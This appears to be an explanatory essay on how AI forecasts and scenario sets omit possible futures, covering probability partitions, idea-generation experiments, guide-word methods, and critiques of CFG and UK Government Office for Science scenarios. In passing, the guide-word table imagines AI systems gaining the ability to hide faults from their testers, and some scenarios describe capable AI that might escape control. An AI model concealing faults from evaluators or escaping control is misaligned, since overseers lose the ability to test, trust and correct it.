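# Missing options in scenarios and forecasts of advanced AI

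## What it means to leave out a possible future

People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from a list of possible futures. A ministry might test a policy against five scenarios for 2030, and a forecaster might divide 100% probability among three speeds of progress. Any future missing from the list gets no attention, however likely it is. The missing-option error is leaving a possible outcome, or a route to one, off the list on which a forecast or plan rests. The error is hard for people using the list to notice, because the probabilities can still add up to 100%, and each scenario can be plausible even if none of them resembles what happens.

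### Futures, lists and trees

Much of this planning concerns transformative AI, AI that changes society and the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) set out the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* while choosing priorities for a grant-maker. He defined it by its effects rather than by its resemblance to a human mind. AI could qualify by doing the work of scientists without human help, by performing the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs at a similar cost, or through surveillance or autonomous weapons powerful enough to drive such a change. A system that speeds up one important science but is useless elsewhere might therefore count.

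A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, and a scenario set is a group of scenarios presented together to show what could happen. For example, in "Plateau", a scenario in CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, AI runs into technical limits, American investment stalls and Europe builds on open-source models. Authors often build scenario sets from dimensions, which are features of the world that could turn out in different ways. Examples from Convergence Analysis, a research group, include the time until transformative AI and the difficulty of making it safe. The group holds that no single choice of dimensions is correct.

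A partition is stricter than a scenario set because its options cannot overlap and must together cover every possible outcome. A scale can provide one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts assigned probabilities to levels on a scale of how much AI will have mattered by 2040. On average, they gave 35% to an impact like that of electricity, 24% to one like that of agriculture and 11% to the top level, comparable to the rise of humans. The remaining 30% went to smaller impacts, and every possible impact falls somewhere on the scale.

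Many questions have no such scale, and the usual way to complete their list of answers is to add a catch-all option, "anything else", which covers the remaining possibilities without naming them. The statistician Leonard Savage recommended this in a debate published in 1962, which Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reprints. His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Asking for the melting point amounts to offering a list of temperatures, and none of them would be right if the metal turned to vapour without melting, or behaved like glass.

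Forecasters and engineers also draw their lists as trees. A probability tree splits the future into branches and gives each one a probability. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that AI systems take over most AI research by 2029 and, if they do, a 50% chance that AI beats human experts at nearly everything by the end of 2030. Multiplying the two gives a 20% chance that both happen. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For a power loss at a data centre, an engineer might list the grid and the backup generator both failing. If the engineer overlooks a flood that could knock out both at once, the estimated probability of a blackout will be too low.

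### A forecast for the end of 2030

A hypothetical forecast has three options for how the most capable AI will compare with human experts at the end of 2030. They loosely follow the grouping in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). "Progress slowed" (30% probability) means that AI has improved since 2026 but beats experts at only a minority of cognitive tasks. "Progress continued" (50%) means that it matches them at most cognitive tasks and beats them in some fields. "Progress took off" (20%) means that it beats them at virtually all cognitive tasks.

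*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists and several other groups how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. The economists' averages were 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. The researchers checked that each person's answers added up to 100%, and they did not offer a "none of these" option. Respondents had to judge how likely a panel of experts was to pick each description as the best overall match. Some option therefore always fits. A 2030 in which AI had not improved at all since 2025 would presumably count as slow progress, because that is the nearest description. Likewise, 14.0% is the chance that "rapid" is the closest of the three descriptions, which is a weaker claim than that the world it describes will arrive.

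### Omission and misjudgment

The plainest case is an outcome that nobody listed. Suppose a war or a treaty shuts the largest computing centres, and the best AI still running at the end of 2030 is weaker than the best of 2026. None of the three options describes that, since even "slowed" means some improvement. A complete halt is missing too, although *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, includes stalled progress as one of its four scenarios. Comparing published lists is an easy way to find gaps in one's own. The forecaster could complete the list by redefining the bottom option as "anything less than continued progress", but slow growth, a halt and a collapse would then share one label, even though a government would prepare for each quite differently.

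Sometimes a list of possible futures includes an outcome but leaves out a route to it. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance rapidly through 2027 and then plateau. By the end of 2030 it might be exactly where several years of modest gains would have put it, so the forecast for that date would be the same. But a ministry that had prepared for gradual change would have had to absorb most of that change in a year or so.

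Leaving out an outcome makes the listed ones look too likely, but leaving out a route to a listed outcome makes that outcome look too unlikely. In the tree above, "took off" has a 20% chance, all of it through automated research. In the other 60% of cases, human researchers might find a breakthrough with the same result. If they do so in 10% of those cases, the chance of "took off" rises by 6 percentage points to 26%. When Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, he supported the estimate by arguing that many paths could lead there, some of which need only a few of the brain's abilities.

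A missing dimension is harder to see, because the list may cover the whole of the scale it uses. The three options for 2030 rank AI on a single scale of ability. They leave open who controls the systems, how widely people use them and what happens to jobs, so each option combines futures that a planner needs to tell apart. The survey by Karger and colleagues suggests how much this can matter. They told respondents that the scenarios described what AI can do, not whether anyone adopts it, and asked about the economy separately. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about the pace of progress, so splitting the three speeds of progress into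 ten would have helped very little on that question.

Authors also exclude outcomes on purpose when they set a scope. The Government Office for Science, for instance, leaves out any policy response by the UK government so that departments can use the scenarios to test policies. That choice is sensible for the purpose, but it produces a missing-option error when someone bases a wider plan on the same scenarios. An official who used them to estimate tax revenue in 2030 would leave out every future in which the government acted. Readers can avoid this error by checking the scope statement.

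Giving a listed outcome too little probability is different from omitting it. If a forecaster gives an AI takeoff 20% and it happens, perhaps the figure should have been 60%, but people could still have prepared for it, and new evidence could have raised its probability. An omitted outcome has no probability to update. The two errors feel alike after the event because both leave people surprised, and a forecast with a catch-all can contain both. Suppose a forecaster puts 2% on "anything else" and computing centres are then shut down. The forecast failed to name the shutdown, and it may also have given the catch-all too little probability.

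### What the unlisted probability does to the listed options

If the forecaster reserves 20% for any other outcome, the three named options share the remaining 80%. If they keep their proportions, the probability of each falls by a fifth.

| Position at the end of 2030 | Nothing reserved | 20% reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slowed | 30% | 24% |
| Progress continued | 50% | 40% |
| Progress took off | 20% | 16% |
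| Anything else | 0% | 20% |

The same step in reverse gives the general rule. If the unlisted probability is *u*, the listed options add up to 1 − *u*. A forecaster who ignores the gap must divide each of them by 1 − *u* to bring the total back to 100%, which inflates every listed option by a factor of 1/(1 − *u*). The factor is only about 1.05 when *u* is 5%, 1.25 when *u* is 20% (which turns 16% back into 20%), and 2 when *u* is 50%. The ratios between the listed options do not change, so "continued" remains two and a half times as likely as "took off". The gap therefore doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which listed future is likelier, but a planner who acts whenever a risk exceeds 18% would act on the 20% in the left-hand column and not on the 16% in the right-hand column.

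On the forecasting platform Metaculus, forecasts on multiple-choice questions must total 100%. If a user's options add up to 98.5%, the "Auto-sum" button spreads the remaining 1.5% over them in proportion, so an option at 40% becomes about 40.6%. This is harmless if the user made an arithmetic mistake, but if they meant to leave 1.5% for something not on the list, the button removes it.

The rule assumes that the missing probability went to the listed options in proportion to their size. This assumption fails when an unlisted outcome resembles one of them. A forecaster who never separated a halt from a slowdown may have loosely included both under "slowed". If the reserved 20% is mostly for a halt, nearly all of it should come out of "slowed", leaving something like 10%, 50% and 20%. Without a reason to suspect such an overlap, shrinking every option in proportion is a reasonable default,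 because it preserves the forecaster's comparisons between the listed options.

When an event could happen in both listed and unlisted futures, *u*, the probability of the unlisted ones, gives a range for the event's probability. Suppose the three listed futures together imply a 25% chance of mass unemployment among office workers by the end of 2030. If *u* is 20%, the listed futures contribute 0.8 × 25%, or 20%. The unlisted futures add between 0% and 20%, so the total is between 20% and 40%. Ignoring the unlisted futures would give 25%, which could be too high or too low.

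Participants in the 1962 debate already disagreed about whether any of this is a real problem. Dennis Lindley, a statistician on Savage's side, saw no problem with leaving *u* out. His probabilities were conditional on no new hypothesis emerging, and if somebody thought of one tomorrow, he would add it. Savage thought the probability of "something else" was usually very small. George Barnard answered that it could be anything up to 1, and he added two objections that also apply to AI. First, nobody can calculate how probable an observation is under "something else", so a new test result may favour "took off" over "slowed" by a definite ratio while its bearing on the catch-all remains unclear. Second, probabilities from different lists are not comparable. For example, the economists' 38.6% for slow progress cannot be compared with a figure for slowing progress on the OECD's list, which lists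 a stall separately.

### Why scenario planners and forecasters treat gaps differently

Scenario planners usually don't claim that their scenarios are complete or assign them probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues state that their scenarios are not collectively exhaustive, assign no likelihoods, and report that the experts they consulted raised the possibility of unknown unknowns. Some scenario reports do include probability assessments, such as the appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe*. The usual caution makes sense because planners use scenarios to test policies, checking where a policy would fail in each one. If a scenario is missing, the policy isn't tested against that future, but the findings from the other tests still hold.

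The probabilities in a forecast must add up to 100%, so omitting a possible outcome distorts the probabilities of the outcomes the forecaster did consider. On questions about a quantity, Metaculus can leave the ends of the range open so that forecasters can assign probability to values outside it. One question about the 2021 peak of a measure of US inflation had an upper bound of 6.5% and resolved as "above 6.5%". If events overturn a key assumption of a question, Metaculus annuls the question and scores nobody. This is fair to the forecasters, but a ministry that planned on the same assumption still faces the consequences.

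The scenario planners' disclaimers help only while people remember them. Egon Pearson, another statistician in the 1962 debate, suggested drily that one should begin by knowing that the probabilities are conditional, and "when you come to the answer you forget about it". Something similar can happen with scenarios. A department that averages a policy's results over five scenarios has in effect given each a probability of 20% and every other future a probability of zero, even if nobody wrote down a number.

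## Generating candidate futures

Planners who build a scenario set first list many candidate futures and then select a few. They cannot select a future that isn't on the list, so it matters how complete such lists usually are. The best measurements of completeness come from psychologists who asked people to list solutions to a problem, explanations of some facts, or goals for a decision.

### How much people leave out

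*Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) summarised six years of such experiments at the University of Oklahoma. The work later appeared in a journal as *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987). In the main task, students listed ways to ease the parking shortage on campus. Other people rated the ideas, and the researchers pooled everyone's ideas for comparison. The typical student listed about 11 actions, of which two or three were good enough to consider seriously. The pooled list had 25 that good. Nearly two-thirds of the students suggested a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was discussing at the time. Only 7% suggested the highest-rated idea, improving the campus transit services. In a follow-up, students who could earn up to a dollar for each good idea scored about the same as students without the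 incentive.

When the researchers asked the students how many good ideas they had failed to think of, the median answers were between 2.5 and 3, although more than 20 were missing. Gettys argued that people are satisfied with lists that should worry them because they search their memory both to produce ideas and to judge how many are left. Any idea they can't recall is therefore missing from the judgment too.

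Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, found a similar gap in people's lists of their own goals, which they might be expected to know well. Business students wrote down everything that mattered to them in choosing a school or a summer internship. They then ticked the goals that applied to them on a master list of about 30 and marked which ones they had already written down. In three studies, with usable data from 62, 70 and 28 participants, students had left out 53% to 56% of the goals they ticked. In the first two studies, more than 70% had left out at least one of their own top five.

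People may tick too many goals when given a list, and the third study included a check on this. Students rated the goals they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, close to the 7.4 they gave the goals they had written down, but rated a decoy planted by the researchers at only 2.9. The students also had a week to think and a real internship to choose, so haste is unlikely to explain why they missed goals. Bond and colleagues didn't report how complete people had believed their lists to be. In a later experiment on choosing a poster, reported in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), 92% of participants accepted that their list was incomplete, but only after they had seen what was missing.

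Listing AI futures is probably harder than listing goals or parking schemes. The students recognised the missing goals as soon as they saw them, but a group listing AI futures may also lack the knowledge needed to think of an important one, and there is no master list to check against.

Some people do much better than these results suggest. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting good students. The 12 averaged 30 ideas each, and nine of them had at least one idea in every broad category. They also did well on a task where their expertise was little help, and they scored about twice as high as undergraduates on a test of finding unusual uses for ordinary objects. By contrast, car mechanics produced incomplete lists of possible car faults, much as novices did. An organiser should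 therefore invite some people who are good at producing ideas, even if they know less about AI than the specialists.

### Writing alone before pooling

Adding people helps, but much of the benefit is lost if they produce the list by talking. In one of Gettys's experiments, people saw which classes a student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be majoring in. One person's list had a 34% chance of including the student's actual major. The chance was 43% for groups of four who talked and 54% when the researchers merged the lists of four people who had worked alone, so the groups that talked got less than half the gain that merging gave.

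The parking task gave a similar result for pairs. Two people talking did not do significantly better than one person alone, and two people's merged lists did better than either. Gettys's team also tried showing people a partner's ideas on a screen, without the two meeting. These pairs produced 41% more actions than the merged lists, but most of the extra ones were small variations on what the partner had written.

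Bond and colleagues (2008) describe a business case that shows how much pooling can add. One of them interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software separately about what the company should aim for. Their combined list had 39 objectives, and the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted. The average executive had named 36% of the objectives, and only one had named more than half. Three objectives came from just one executive each, so a slightly smaller panel could easily have missed some of them. This is an argument for collecting a written list from every participant in a workshop on AI futures before the first discussion.

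### Prompts, examples and targets

People who think they have run out of ideas can produce more when given a good prompt. In another parking experiment, Gettys's team waited until participants said they could think of nothing else, then gave them cues. Participants given general strategies, such as finding more parking without building more spaces, added 3.4 actions on average. Those given a specific example of the same strategy, such as painting the lines closer together, added only 1.3.

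Seeing examples at the start can even make people miss more goals. In the 2010 paper, Bond and colleagues asked 158 business students to list their goals in choosing a school. Those who started with four sample goals later recognised an average of 10.8 that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for those who started with a blank page. Students who started with category headings wrote more goals but missed just as many. Headings seem to work better on a second pass. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic listed an average of 7.25 goals unaided, then added 4.5 when they saw headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", although part of that gain may have come from having a second try.

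A facilitator shouldn't open a workshop by presenting a famous AI scenario. Published sets, such as the OECD's four scenarios, are more useful after everyone has written their own list of possible futures. Headings for different kinds of factors are also more useful at that stage. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, look for technological, economic, political, social, environmental and legal factors. A group that has thought only about computing power might then add, under "legal", a court ruling that makes most training data unusable.

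The most useful experiment for a facilitator compared ways of asking people for more goals. After 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 goals for an internship, Bond and colleagues gave each student one of six instructions. Five included a warning that people typically list less than half of their important goals on the first attempt.

| Instruction after the first list | Average number of goals added |
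|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 |

The warning accounted for most of the effect. Without it, only a fifth of the students added any goals. After the warning, students added goals that were about as important to them as the ones they had listed first. Bond and colleagues suggest a target of roughly doubling the first list. With AI futures, a target might lead people to split one idea into several ("progress stalls in 2028", "progress stalls in 2029"), so it is better to count only futures that would call for different preparations.

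### Explaining a future that has "already happened"

Another procedure is to state an outcome as a fact and ask how it came about. A participant might read: "It is January 2031, and the best AI system in use is weaker than the best of 2026. Write the history of the past four years." Psychologists call this prospective hindsight. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington tested it in 1989 and found that people gave richer explanations mainly because they treated the event as certain. The shift in time itself had little effect. If that is right, the instruction should state that the event happened, but it doesn't need to give a future date.

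Ramirez and colleagues describe the typical scenario as a story told by someone in the future who recounts what led there. At Unum, a British insurer, groups received cards with opposite claims, such as AI creating skilled jobs or AI displacing workers on a large scale. They then worked out a sequence of events that could lead to a given set of outcomes by 2040. The company's strategy ran only to 2030, but the exercise used a later date to widen the range of ideas.

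The method is better at finding routes to an outcome than at finding new outcomes, because someone has to supply the outcome first. It can also narrow what people think of next. In an experiment that Gettys summarises, participants explained one outcome chosen by the researchers and then listed other ways the situation could turn out. They kept returning to the factors in their first explanation, and their predictions leaned the same way. A group should therefore give different people different outcomes to explain, including some odd ones. In an earlier experiment, people who had seen an explanation based on an unusual reading of the facts then produced more types of explanation, while seeing a conventional one made little difference.

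### Guide words

Safety engineers use a more mechanical method called a hazard and operability study. They take a statement of how part of a plant should work, such as "coolant flows to the reactor", and combine it with a fixed set of words such as "no", "less" and "reverse". For each combination, such as "no flow", they ask what could cause it and what would follow. The table applies the same words to a statement about AI, "frontier AI capability keeps rising to 2030", where "frontier" means the most capable systems.

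| Guide word | Candidate future |
|---|---|
| No | Progress halts, and the best system of 2030 can do no more than the best of 2026 |
| Less | Progress continues, but each gain costs far more than the last |
| More | AI systems take over AI research and make several years' progress in one |
| Reverse | A war or a treaty shuts the largest computing centres, and the best remaining systems are weaker |
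| Part of | AI beats experts in mathematics and programming but barely improves at running an organisation |
| As well as | Capability rises, and so does the systems' ability to hide faults from the people testing them |
| Early | Nearly all the progress comes by the end of 2027, and a plateau follows |
| Late | Little changes until 2029, and then capability jumps |
| Other than | The frontier stops mattering much, because cheap systems that anyone can run are good enough for nearly every use |

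Only "less" and "more" lead to futures that the three-option forecast for 2030 already names. The forecast's third option, "progress continued", is close to the original sentence. "No" and "reverse" produce the halt and the decline that the forecast left out. "Early" and "late" produce different routes, possibly to the same level of capability. "Part of", "as well as" and "other than" point to dimensions that a single scale of ability can't show. "Other than" is the hardest to use because it gives no direction, so a group should spend more time on it than on the rest.

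The closest experimental support is the parking study, in which general cues worked much better than specific examples. But those cues were written for shortages, and guide words are more abstract, so they could help less. The results also depend heavily on the sentence the guide words are applied to. Nothing in the table concerns who owns the most capable systems, because the sentence doesn't mention ownership. Covering ownership requires a separate round on a sentence such as "Private companies control the most capable systems". In that round, "reverse" might give a state takeover, and "part of" might give a split between private models and public computing centres.

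Planners can find those sentences by looking for the "ghost scenario", Ramirez and colleagues' term for the future that an organisation's present strategy takes for granted. Fazer, a Finnish food company, interviewed its senior managers and found 15 shared assumptions. In one resulting scenario, efforts against climate change failed. Managers had thought about climate change mainly in terms of cutting emissions, and the scenario led them to consider how crop failures would affect their suppliers and customers. A ministry could review its AI strategy in the same way and apply the guide words to each assumption it finds.

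### Language models and other software

There is still little evidence on whether language models find futures that people miss. Ramirez and colleagues describe how Fazer and Unum used the models in 2024 and 2025. Unum asked a model for arguments for and against an assumption, with links to sources, which its staff then read. Both firms had models turn workshop notes into stories. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that this cut the time needed to produce the stories and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. Two of the four authors worked at the firms, and the article doesn't include a count of the futures the models added. The cases are therefore evidence that models speed up the writing, but they don't show whether models find futures that people miss.

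Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, are pessimistic about replacing a varied group of people with a model. If they are right, asking one model for 50 futures is a poor substitute for asking people from several fields, but it could still be a useful addition. In the 1970s, Gettys's team built a simple program that stored many people's associations and suggested possible answers in the task about students' majors. The program raised the chance that a list contained the right answer by about 13 percentage points for experts and 19 for others, while the answers people added to its suggestions contributed less than one point. Unlike the future of AI, that task had a fixed set of answers.

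Until better studies exist, a planner can run a small test. Participants write their lists of futures first, so that the model's answers don't narrow their thinking. The planner then runs the model several times with different prompts, mixes its futures with the human ones, and asks someone who doesn't know which is which to remove duplicates and mark the futures worth preparing for. The model's contribution is whatever remains that only it produced. If that is mostly familiar stories in new wording, more runs are unlikely to help.

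Other software can search a defined space of futures completely. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a planning program that takes a model of a subject, a starting position and a limit on the number of events, and returns one scenario for every distinct result it can reach. The test started from the world as it stood on 1 January 2021, with a limit of five events. For six countries, the program produced eight scenarios, which included all three wars that broke out among them over the next five years. For shipping through the Suez Canal, it found both the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea in late 2023, but missed the production stops that followed in January 2024. The successes deserve some discount because the researchers already knew what had happened when they published. The miss shows that even an exhaustive search can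 leave out futures, because the program can only combine events that someone has put into the model.

### When to stop

Most sessions end when nobody has anything to add, which is weak evidence that the list is complete. The students who simply reviewed their goals added about half a goal on average, while those who had heard the warning added five times as many. In Engelmann and Gettys's experiment, the graduate students had to say twice that they were out of ideas before the first session ended, and they added only 2.3 ideas each over the following week. Yet the average student had 26 distinct ideas, while the 12 lists together had 180.

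When a session stops producing new futures, the participants have exhausted what they can recall with that prompt, and the next step is to change either the people or the prompt. An organiser could bring in someone from another field, such as an insurer or a trade unionist, or apply the guide words to a new assumption. Simply allowing more time helps less. When people returned to the parking problem after a week, they mostly elaborated on their earlier ideas. A reasonable rule is to stop after two or three such changes in a row have produced only variations on futures already on the list. No experiment here has tested that rule, and a group with a lot at stake should continue for longer. The organiser should also keep everyone's original list, because the number of futures that only one person named helps estimate how many are still missing.

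## Building scenario sets from crossed uncertainties and from stories

Several dozen possible futures are too many to plan with, so planners reduce them to a handful of scenarios. Many choose critical uncertainties, factors they judge both important and hard to predict, and then combine different outcomes of each. Others write a single story forward from the present. Both methods leave out far more futures than they keep, but at different stages.

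### Two uncertainties, four scenarios

The simplest method crosses two uncertainties. A group ranks the factors on its list by importance and by how hard they are to predict, then picks two that rank high on both. A health ministry, for example, might pick how capable AI becomes by 2030 and how widely hospitals use it. The group then describes two contrasting outcomes for each factor, which gives a grid with four corners, and writes a story for each corner.

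| | Limited use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | AI remains a tool for a few specialists | Hospitals build modest systems into nearly everything they do |
| Fast progress | AI could do most clinical paperwork, but liability law and mistrust keep it out | AI does most clinical paperwork, and hospitals reorganise around it |

The grid makes the group write about futures that its members might not have proposed otherwise. For example, courts, unions and old computer systems could keep the use of AI limited despite fast progress, a combination that sounds odd at first. If the group skips that corner of the grid, everyone can see the gap.

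The group loses options earlier, when it chooses its two uncertainties. Six candidates give 15 possible pairs, and each pair leaves the other four factors off the grid. The ministry's grid leaves out who owns the systems and whether they are safe. The writers have to settle those questions inside each story, and they will probably choose whatever seems natural to them. The two factors also need to be fairly independent. If fast progress almost always brings wide use, two of the corners are close to impossible and the group effectively has only two scenarios.

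### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis allows more dimensions. Planners list the possible outcomes of each uncertainty, form every combination, and discard those that don't make sense. The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of outcomes, so five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations, and nine give 512.

Assessing 512 whole futures would take too much work, so planners usually assess pairs of outcomes instead. Five two-way uncertainties have 40 such pairs. If the planners decide that "low capability" cannot go with "wide use", they delete every combination that contains both, which is a quarter of the total. A mistaken judgment about one pair therefore removes eight of the 32 futures.

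The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) chose this method because it can handle more than two axes. CFG started with 25 factors and dropped those that seemed to be mainly causes or consequences of others, which left nine. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. It turned the remaining nine into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. It then discarded combinations of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into ten storylines. After expert review, these became five main scenarios with alternative endings.

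CFG describes four rules for discarding combinations, which on their own would leave 210 of the 512. One rule removed futures with powerful open models, which anyone can download, but no large-scale misuse. CFG did not consider these futures unlikely. It thought misuse mattered more for policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. (The formula printed beside this rule describes the opposite pair, so anyone reusing the method should follow the prose.)

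Another rule removed the quarter of combinations in which the American and Chinese governments race before AI has automated much of AI research. CFG reasoned that without the acceleration from automated research, AI would not become a high enough security priority for this to happen. But governments also invest in a technology because of what they expect it to do. CFG's definition of a race requires only that both governments launch big projects to outpace each other, for instance by investing more than $10 billion. They could do that well before AI automates research, so the rule may have excluded a real possibility.

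The expert review also added a possible future. CFG's "Arms Race" scenario originally led to open conflict between the United States and China, but some reviewers thought a long standoff more plausible, so CFG wrote both endings. Reviewers can therefore identify missing futures as well as judge whether the existing scenarios are believable, provided someone asks them to.

### Stories written forward from the present

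An author can also work forward from today's facts without a grid, writing what happens over the next few months, treating it as settled, and asking what the main actors would do next. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027* this way and released it in April 2025. They wrote one period after another, without aiming for any particular ending, until they reached one, then scrapped the draft and started again. The ending they reached was a disaster, so they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

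In a dated story, the writer has to explain how and when events happen. A grid can put "fast progress" and "an international treaty" in the same future without anyone checking whether governments could sign the treaty in time. A writer who has to date the negotiations may discover that there isn't enough time for them. Explaining how and when events happen also helps writers find routes that a grid would miss.

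Stories are much worse at covering different outcomes. A story with ten points where events could go either of two ways has 1,024 possible paths. *AI 2027* follows two complete paths, and both lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, so neither helps a ministry prepare for a plateau in AI progress. The rejected paths are also hard to recover unless the author kept notes at each turning point, whereas anyone can use a grid to list the combinations that the planners left out.

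The two approaches work well together. CFG chose its combinations and then drafted each scenario year by year. Some scenarios shared the same opening until an event separated them, so readers can see where the futures diverge and what to watch for.

### The British scenarios of 2023

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has built two sets of AI scenarios and described its choices in unusual detail. A UK government paper presented the first five scenarios in October 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) gives the full account.

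The team worked in four stages:

1. It identified 27 uncertain factors from research and expert workshops, and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.
2. It described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations.
3. It tested every outcome against every other, discarded the least plausible combinations, and was left with 13. Experts then voted to choose five.
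4. It wrote a full story for each of the five and scored it from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

Outcomes dropped out at every stage, starting with the grouping of factors. "Use" combined seven factors, including business adoption, public attitudes and criminal misuse. A single setting of high or low cannot describe a country where companies rely on AI but most voters dislike it. The team could restore such details in the stories, but only for the five combinations that remained.

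The capability scale also limited the scenarios, because it stopped at an early form of AI that could do most mental work as well as a human and could improve itself. Superintelligence lay beyond the scale. GO-Science listed it as a "wildcard", meaning a radical outcome that was possible but unlikely by 2030, and suggested using wildcards as shocks when testing a plan. This is better than leaving superintelligence out, because readers can at least see what the scale excludes.

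The coherence test relied on experts' views about which outcomes belong together. The experts thought high capability fitted best with controlled access, because advanced systems would need the resources of big companies. They expected low capability to go with open access, because smaller developers would have time to catch up. But the scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI" combined high capability with open access, and "AI Disappoints" combined low capability with controlled access. The test therefore seems to have removed only the combinations that experts found hardest to believe.

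The vote was meant to produce a diverse and interesting set of scenarios. Those criteria are sensible for a workshop, but they have little to do with probability, so a likely but dull future could easily lose. Planners who hold a vote like this should publish the whole shortlist so that users can still consider the scenarios that lost.

Like the 2026 set, this one deliberately left out new action by the British government. Most of the experts thought good outcomes would need such action, so the team also left out any largely favourable future. Half of the original 32 combinations had high global cooperation, but none of the final five scored above 3 for it. GO-Science acknowledged that it was "implausible" to imagine the government doing nothing before 2030.

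This choice may have affected how people saw AI. GO-Science showed the scenarios to 32 members of the public, who found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. It thought the design of the scenarios had probably contributed. The design can't have been the only cause, because participants had expressed more concern than excitement before seeing the scenarios.

### The update of June 2026

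The Government Office for Science updated the set in 2026. It broadly kept the five uncertainties but made job losses a separate one, after reviewers pointed out that how widely people use AI and how it affects jobs are different questions. Six uncertainties on five-point scales give 15,625 combinations, from which the office again produced five scenarios. It describes the coherence test and the vote only for the 2023 set, and four of the new scenarios closely resemble earlier ones, so the update looks more like a revision of the old five than a new search through the combinations.

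The table places each new scenario below the old ones it most resembles. "Safety" became "security" in 2026, and "use" became "adoption".

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints (2023) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Slow Burn (2026) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" (2023) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | – | 2 |
| Open Frontier (2026) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
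| AI Disrupts the Workforce (2023) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | – | 1 |
| Transformation Economy (2026) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI (2023) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (2023) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | – | 2 |
| Take-Off (2026) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Augmented Growth (2026, new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

These are the scores in the stories themselves. Annex C, where the office compares the two sets, gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.

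Five scenarios can cover only a small part of such a large space, so the choice of five matters a great deal. Only 1,220 of the 15,625 combinations, about 8%, are within one point of at least one of the five scenarios on all six scales. This share can't be used to estimate the chance that the set misses the future, because many of the other combinations make little sense and some are much more likely than others.

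None of the 15,625 combinations describes a halt or decline in AI capability. The office set each scale to run from the lowest to the highest outcome it considered plausible for 2030, and even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than that of 2026. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. The 2023 scale started far lower, with systems that answered when prompted and worked under human oversight. Raising the bottom of the scale made sense once AI agents could carry out long tasks by themselves, but setting it above today's level excluded a standstill.

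The office also rules out a possibility in an annex, where readers could easily miss it. For the scenarios with high adoption and heavy job losses, it assumes that Britain is not cut off from other countries' models. A department that plans to run its services on American AI might consider losing access to be the most important risk.

### High capability with low adoption

The Government Office for Science lists as a limitation that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to higher adoption. It accepts that adoption could lag behind capability if access is restricted, or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. None of its five scenarios is among the 2,500 combinations with a capability of 4 or 5 and an adoption of 1 or 2.

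The 2023 set did include such a future. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scored 5 for capability but 2 for use, because its powerful new tools were unsafe and had only just appeared. In 2026 the office merged it with "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" to make Take-Off, saying that the two overlapped. Both involved very capable AI that might escape control, but they differed in almost every other way. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" had open models, poor safety and limited use, while the system in "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" belonged to a single company, had passed its safety checks and was in use almost everywhere.

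The merger left a single scenario at the top of the capability scale. Three of the 2023 scenarios scored 4 or 5 for capability, and together they covered open and controlled access, good and poor safety, and wide and limited use. In the 2026 set, the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything also has restricted access, poor security, high adoption and mass job losses. An official planning for the possibility that such AI is secure has no scenario to work from.

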